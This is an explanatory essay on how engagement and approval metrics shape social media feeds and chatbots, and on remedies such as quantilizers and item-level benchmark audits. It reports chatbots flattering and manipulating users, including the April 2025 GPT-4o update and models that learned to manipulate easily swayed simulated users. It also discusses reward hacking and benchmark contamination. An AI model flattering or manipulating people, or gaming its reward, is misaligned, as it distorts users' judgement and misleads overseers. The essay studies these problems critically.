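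Return visits are more informative than session length in this model, because the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. But a visit shows only that the user doesn't expect it to leave her worse off, and she would visit in every row of the table except the last.

The model treats the reflective side as the true judge of what is good for the user, which is open to dispute because people can be snobbish about their own pleasures. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much impulse matters in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some to cut their use and gave others a tool for limiting it. In 2022 they estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use, which is a large share but leaves most use with some other cause.

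### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Another way to test engagement is to ask people about the items it selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers compared them with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

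Twitter's ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). These tweets also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though it chose political tweets that they said they wanted less.

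Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit can't show whether the feelings lasted.

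### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook tried to optimise its feed for something closer to well-being than time spent. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The idea was reasonable, since some research had linked conversation with friends to better well-being than passive scrolling.

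In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that showed how Facebook had turned the idea into a score. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, adjusted for how close the people were. But arguments also produce long comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent.

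This is weaker evidence than an experiment because Frances Haugen, a former employee, chose which documents to copy, and a party that attacks its rivals may want to blame an algorithm. Stronger evidence comes from a later change. In September 2020, according to the Washington Post, Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active as before. So at least one part of the score had been doing harm without increasing engagement.

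### Paying people to leave

An experiment in autumn 2018 suggests that people may use Facebook even when a break from it would slightly improve their well-being. Allcott and other economists recruited American users who would give up Facebook for four weeks for less than $102, and paid a random group of the 1,661 participants to do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time offline, including with family and friends. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers put at 25 to 40 per cent of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as group training. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, and their views on policy became less polarised. Weeks after the payments ended, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

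A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller gains. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than people who left for one week, on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.04.

Even so, participants in the 2018 experiment typically wanted about $100 to stay away for a month. They may misjudge what Facebook does to their mood, they may use it for news and contact, which a mood index doesn't measure, or they may stay because everyone else does. In a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students who used TikTok wanted an average of $59 to leave it for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. People can therefore use a product heavily and want a lot of money to quit it, yet still wish it did not exist.

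### Did the algorithms polarise people?

Feeds' effect on political attitudes has been harder to find than their effect on mood. In a project with Meta, Facebook's parent company, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Facebook users with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the site. They saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no change in polarisation, either in views on issues or in feelings about the other party.

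This is strong evidence against a large, quick effect on individuals. It is weaker evidence about the years before 2020. It also reveals less about what happens when a ranking leads politicians and publishers to change what they post, because the chronological feed drew on the same posts. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ordinary feed in the experiment may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

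Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, had mixed results. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, but moving the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. That could also explain why switching off Facebook's ranking changed so little. Neither move affected how people felt about the other party. However, in a ten-day experiment during the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts up or down users' feeds, and feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

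Researchers have also disputed the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extremism. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2020 that many people who commented on milder right-wing channels later commented on more extreme ones. Recommendations may have drawn these people in, or they may have looked for such videos themselves. Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans later that year and found that 0.6 per cent of them, or about seven people, accounted for 80 per cent of the viewing time on extremist channels. Viewers of these channels mostly subscribed to them or came from links on other sites, and tended to have already held resentful views about race or gender.

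Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to separate the algorithm's effect from the viewer's choices. Each account first copied a real person's viewing history. Some then kept copying the person, while others only followed recommendations. For people with heavily partisan histories, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than their own choices did. YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, so these studies leave open what happened earlier. But they make it unlikely that recommendations alone explain most extremist viewing in the years they cover.

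### How approval can reward flattery

Developers can optimise chatbots for approval as well as use. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed about 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

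The bias in any one comparison was small. A single feature of this kind changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Training can magnify such a difference, though. Suppose agreeable answers win 56 per cent of comparisons and are otherwise no different. By the usual formula, a reward model will score them 0.24 points higher. If a developer subtracts *λ* times the KL divergence from the reward, the ideal result of training is

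$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{0.24/\lambda}$$

With *λ* at 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 92 per cent of the time, although raters had only a slight preference for agreement. (A true reward could be magnified in the same way, which is why developers train on rewards at all.)

Average results can also hide harm to a minority of users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A company that checked only average behaviour would have missed the problem, though such users may be harder to identify among real people than in a simulation.

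### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such failure in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

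In the usual tests, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The New York Times later reported that users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results.

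The user trial could not have served as an independent check. If people tend to approve of flattery, rewarding approval will produce flattery, which will then pass any test based on approval. Here the experts' impressions were a better guide than the metrics, the reverse of METR's trial. The experts could judge the model's behaviour directly, while METR's developers had to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI.

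On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if user trials looked good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

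### What flattering chatbots do to judgement

Experiments since then suggest that people like flattering chatbots and show worse judgement after using them. In a 2026 article in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 49 per cent more often than people did. They also ran experiments with about 2,400 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one instructed not to flatter. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about a quarter more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

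In three experiments with more than 3,000 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations about politics with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and tended to think it was unbiased.

Both sets of experiments measured opinions soon after a conversation, so they don't show whether anyone lost a friend or continued to hold extreme views. Longer studies are rarer. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the experiment did not assign how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

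AI companies now mostly deny that they optimise for time spent. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. When it announced advertising in January 2026, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, published the same month, allow Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

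Return visits are a better measure than minutes of use, but they are a poor test for flattery, because flattery made Cheng's participants more willing to return. Companies may also feel pressure to treat return visits as a target. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Courts and regulators on addictive design

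Courts have begun to decide whether social media companies are liable for designs that keep people using them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and harmed a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she became addicted as a child. According to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’: Meta, YouTube found liable in historic verdict*, she received $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and both companies appealed in July. Meta had argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. Because the verdict concerns one person, it doesn't establish how often these products cause harm.

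The companies have since settled most of the cases that were about to produce more verdicts. In August Meta reached agreements with nearly every American state that were worth up to $18 billion over ten years, and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* notes that $5 billion of this depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap making similar deals. Such a condition makes sense if a company that reduces its own engagement would otherwise lose teenagers to its rivals. A second Los Angeles test case ended during jury selection in November, when Snap, the last defendant, settled, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. (The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerned data privacy rather than addictive design.)

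The European Commission has gone further and challenged the metric itself. It reached preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act against TikTok's design in February 2026 and against Instagram's and Facebook's in July, citing features such as infinite scroll. On 6 November it argued that TikTok's recommendation system treats repeated viewing of videos about weight loss or sadness as interest and supplies more of them, which can harm vulnerable people. It proposed that TikTok stop using watch time to choose videos and rely more on what users explicitly ask for, according to its announcement, which appears in Greek in advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*.

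None of these findings is final. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were fundamentally inaccurate. TikTok can still contest the findings or offer changes. If it loses, it could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Milli and colleagues' results give the proposed remedy some support, because a feed based on stated preferences contained less anger. They also suggest that such a feed could show people less from their political opponents.

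European law requires TikTok to offer a non-personalised feed. A Commission official said that only 0.2 per cent of users choose it, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). This gives defenders of engagement only weak evidence that users prefer the personalised feed, because people often keep an app's default setting, and a feed with no personalisation is a poor substitute for one that responds to what they ask for.

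## Can better measurement repair what bad metrics do?

The European Commission's proposed remedy for TikTok would replace watch time with a measure of what users explicitly ask for. Reformers favour repairs of this kind because they think much of the damage comes from careless design and that better measures would prevent it. Other critics want to rely less on metrics, either by attaching weaker rewards to them or by leaving more decisions to people.

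Thomas and Uminsky want to reform how organisations use metrics but still keep them, because data can correct hunches. They propose using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the decisions will affect.

### Several metrics, until someone adds them up

Many metrics are harder to game than one. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of Clifford Chance, an international law firm that stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. These cover far more of what makes a good lawyer. But a bonus is a single sum of money, so the firm still has to combine its assessments on all seven criteria into one figure.

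Combining the measures brings back much of the original problem. Suppose a company scores two chatbots out of 100 for accuracy and clarity.

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Clarity | Total with equal weights | Total with 70 per cent on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 81 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher if accuracy counts for more than 60 per cent. Both weightings are reasonable, and further testing can't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what matters. Once developers know the weights, the total also becomes a single target. With 70 per cent on accuracy, a team can lose two points of clarity for every point of accuracy it gains and still report progress.

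Overall figures can mislead even when nobody has chosen any weights. Suppose 90 per cent of well-off pupils and 60 per cent of poor pupils pass an exam at one school, and 85 and 55 per cent pass at another. The first school does better with both groups, but if a fifth of its pupils are well off, compared with four-fifths at the second, its overall pass rate is 66 per cent and the second's is 79. Manheim cites research that found such reversals in American education rankings, where diverse areas that looked worse overall served every group better.

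Thomas and Uminsky warn against combining a set of metrics into one score. A company that scores chatbots separately on accuracy and clarity can see what each chatbot does well, but someone then has to choose between them. Extra metrics add little protection if people can exploit them all in the same way. In Manheim's example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test, and it takes up more teaching time. Ten chatbot benchmarks marked by the same language model would have a similar weakness.

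Qualitative accounts can reveal what a metric actually measures. Thomas and Uminsky describe research in which a model used medical records to predict strokes. Some of its best predictors, such as a past colonoscopy or an accidental injury, made no medical sense. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke rather than who had had a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who used health care a lot. Someone who had put off seeing a doctor because of the cost could have explained the problem.

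Collecting such accounts isn't enough. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a launch because of them. OpenAI knew of its expert testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o and released it anyway.

Thomas and Uminsky also recommend involving the people affected by metrics in designing them from the start. This could expose assumptions that engineers don't notice, but it won't make people agree. Manheim points out that a committee whose members have incompatible goals may settle on a measure that serves none of them. The main support for Thomas and Uminsky's framework is a long series of cases in which metrics failed. These cases are good evidence that organisations need a remedy, but much weaker evidence that the framework works.

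### What each safeguard costs

Manheim advises designers to agree on the goal first, then work out what causes it, and then look for things to measure. Before introducing a metric, they should imagine how people would game it, which he calls pre-gaming. Afterwards they should review it regularly, because behaviour changes. He also describes ways to make gaming harder, each of which has drawbacks.

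| Technique | How it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the metric secret | People can't aim at a number they don't know | They work it out over time |
| Choose the metric afterwards | Evaluators can ignore results that people have gamed | Evaluators can favour whomever they like |
| Set the weights at random | Gaming pays less on average | Rewards seem unfair |
| Include human judgement | Colleagues notice sloppy work that a count would miss | People flatter their evaluators |
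| Set a standard, not a maximum | Nobody gains from extreme scores | People stop once they reach the standard |

A limit can become a target. Manheim gives the example of rules that cap airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so crews may now be more overworked than before.

His simplest suggestion is to keep measuring performance but stop basing rewards, such as bonuses, on the results. A company could use the figures to identify who is excelling and who is falling behind, and ask the first group to mentor the second. He thinks introducing a mediocre system too early is often far worse than having none.

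### When a weaker reward gets better work

Economists have worked out when rewarding part of a job does more harm than good. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. An hour of effort is worth *v*<sub>1</sub> to the pupils if she spends it on basic skills and *v*<sub>2</sub> if she spends it on reasoning. For every extra hour she gives to basic skills, she gives *k* hours less to reasoning. The school pays her a bonus of *α* for each hour's worth of improvement in test scores. In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus is

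$$\alpha = \frac{v_1 - k v_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 c}$$

The numerator is the value of another hour on basic skills, minus the value of the reasoning it displaces. The denominator allows for luck, where *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the random error in the test results, *r* is how much the teacher dislikes uncertain pay, and *c* is how much the bonus has to rise to get one more hour from her.

Let *v*<sub>1</sub> be £20 and *k* be 0.5, and suppose the teacher doesn't mind uncertain pay, so *r* is zero. If reasoning were worthless, the best bonus would be £20. If an hour of reasoning is also worth £20, the best bonus falls to £10. If it is worth £40, the best bonus is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher would respond eagerly to a bonus. Above £40 the formula gives a negative bonus, but a school that paid less for higher scores would tempt teachers to lower them, so in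 practice it should pay no bonus.

The dispute over teachers' pay therefore depends heavily on *k*. The case for a bonus is stronger if practice in basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, which means *k* is negative, and weaker if teaching one takes hours away from the other.

In a more extreme example, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects these entirely. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to do so. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to prefer one use of his hours to another, so he can follow the owner's wishes. The fixed fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

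This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus because they take some pleasure in it. Developers can't count on that when they train a chatbot. Weakening its reward helps only if the model already did reasonably well at whatever the reward leaves out.

Another remedy is to divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the other tasks in a second job with weaker rewards. The software company that doubled its pull requests could have tried this by giving code review to programmers it didn't judge by their output.

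The fast-food industry fits the theory. Franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. An owner gains if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so a strong reward for this month's sales is less likely to make her neglect its future. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply to manage a restaurant.

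### Choosing at random from the better options

Developers can also make a machine pursue a metric less strongly. They can stop training early or use a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a probability for each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it, and ranks the actions by the metric. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the relative probabilities of the actions in that fraction.

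No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *D* is the original distribution and *Q* the quantilizer's, it follows that for any harm the metric fails to count,

$$E_Q[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[\text{harm}]$$

Suppose one in 10,000 of the trading plans that people would choose causes a market crash costing £100 million. The average cost of a person's plan is then £10,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent raises this average to £100,000 at most. If the crash plan is the most profitable, a system that maximises profit will choose it every time and cause £100 million of damage.

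A quantilizer performs worse where the metric is accurate, because it often passes over the best plan. The bound also depends on the original distribution. If people often cause crashes, a quantilizer may cause ten times as many. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The bound covers a single choice, so if a harmful plan takes six separate choices and each becomes ten times as likely, the whole plan could become a million times as likely.

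Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the metric can underrate an action. Without that limit, people's actions may be acceptable on average only because some low-scoring ones do a great deal of unmeasured good, and a quantilizer discards low-scoring actions.

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple computer environments. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finish line, but the metric rewarded it for being far to the right. A system trained to maximise the metric stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations beat the maximiser in all three environments. However, they did somewhat worse than simple imitation in two of them, including a pinball game, the only environment where the theory provided a guarantee. In the third,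 a hopping robot, the strictest quantilizer did much better than imitation. The experiments therefore support relying less on the metric, but give only mixed support for using quantilizers to do so.

Picking the best of *n* answers has a similar bound, since no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely, but the bound loosens as *n* grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the true reward eventually falls as *n* rises, as it did for Gao and colleagues. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the proxy score of atypical answers before picking the best. This should work if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, though a brilliant answer may also be atypical.

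### Letting outsiders check the scores

Proposals for AI benchmarks mostly aim to make scores easier to check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish each question, each model's response and the mark for that response, as well as the total score. The researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

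With models' results on individual questions, anyone can check whether strong models do better than weak ones on each question. For one MMLU question, the correlation between models' scores on that question and on the rest of the test was 0.84. For others it was near zero or negative, which may mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. MMLU-Pro, a harder version that experts had reviewed, had fewer such questions but still some.

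The archive also exposed a likely fault in a test of basic deduction from the bAbI collection. A typical question is what Emily fears, given that she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. When the researchers grouped questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another. The scores may therefore partly reflect which animals a model tends to name.

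Some evaluators, including Stanford's HELM project, already publish item-level data, but most do not. Critics worry that publishing it will leak test questions into training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers that evaluators can hold some questions back, restrict access or publish after a delay, and that the extra work is modest because the responses already exist. OpenEval is good evidence that item-level data reveals faults, though someone still has to fix them.

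Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every published score to come with an audit trail recording how people reviewed the benchmark, which unstated requirements its tests contain and what its makers did about leaks. The trail would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He cites a 2024 study of two programming tests in which models did better on problems resembling their training data than on those least like it. A single average would hide these gaps, which ranged from 32 to 62.5 per cent.

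Companies have adopted only parts of this proposal. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic added footnotes about memorised problems when they released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem after auditing SWE-bench Pro. It also advertised a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal benchmark that nobody outside the company can check. Audits clearly find serious faults, but this doesn't show that buyers would read the details or choose better tools as a result.

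Private and regularly renewed tests are more common. LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems and records when each one appeared. It found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on one website's problems published from September 2023 onwards than on its earlier ones, which suggests that the models had seen the earlier ones in training. New questions can expose such contamination, as Scale AI's new school maths problems also did for some models.

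Keeping test questions private makes their faults harder for outsiders to find, and how private they are depends on who has access. FrontierMath's problems were mostly secret, but OpenAI, which paid for them, could see many of them. Manheim thinks secret measures work best if evaluators use them once and then replace them. An evaluator could publish each retired set of questions, which would let outsiders check the old scores. But a new set may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare.

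Trials with real users come closest to measuring what people want from AI. In 2025 Andrew Bean and other researchers at Oxford gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical cases. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their usual sources. The cases were invented, but testing the chatbots alone would not have revealed this gap.

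In another 2025 study, OpenAI and a Kenyan clinic company, Penda Health, examined nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without, but the study found no clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. Companies still release most models based on benchmark results, because trials are expensive and a newer model may be released before a trial is finished.

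### Hidden bias and new targets

Reformers have good reason to distrust plans that leave more to judgement, because people who decide without numbers can be biased without anyone, even themselves, noticing. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with typically white names got about 50 per cent more replies than comparable ones with typically Black names. The researchers found this gap only by counting replies across many employers, since no single employer's decision would have revealed it.

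A crude measure can also be fairer than the judgement it replaces. A large Florida school district used to rely on teachers and parents to suggest children for its gifted programme. When it began screening every child with a short test, the number of Black and Hispanic children in the programme rose sharply, as David Card and Laura Giuliano reported in 2016. Combining metrics with judgement doesn't necessarily prevent bias. Manheim warns that managers who can choose when to apply a metric may use it to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

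Critics who want decisions to rely less on metrics can answer that every repair creates a new target. Developers can train on published test questions, and a company can treat an audit trail as a formality. Manheim describes how England's phonics check, a short reading test for five- and six-year-olds, began as a way to find children who needed help and soon became a way to judge schools.

In 2012 and 2013 teachers marked the tests themselves and knew that the pass mark was 32 out of 40. Far more children scored 32 than 31. From 2014 the government withheld the pass mark until after the tests, and the jump at 32 became smaller. It did not disappear, probably because the pass mark was 32 again and teachers could guess it.
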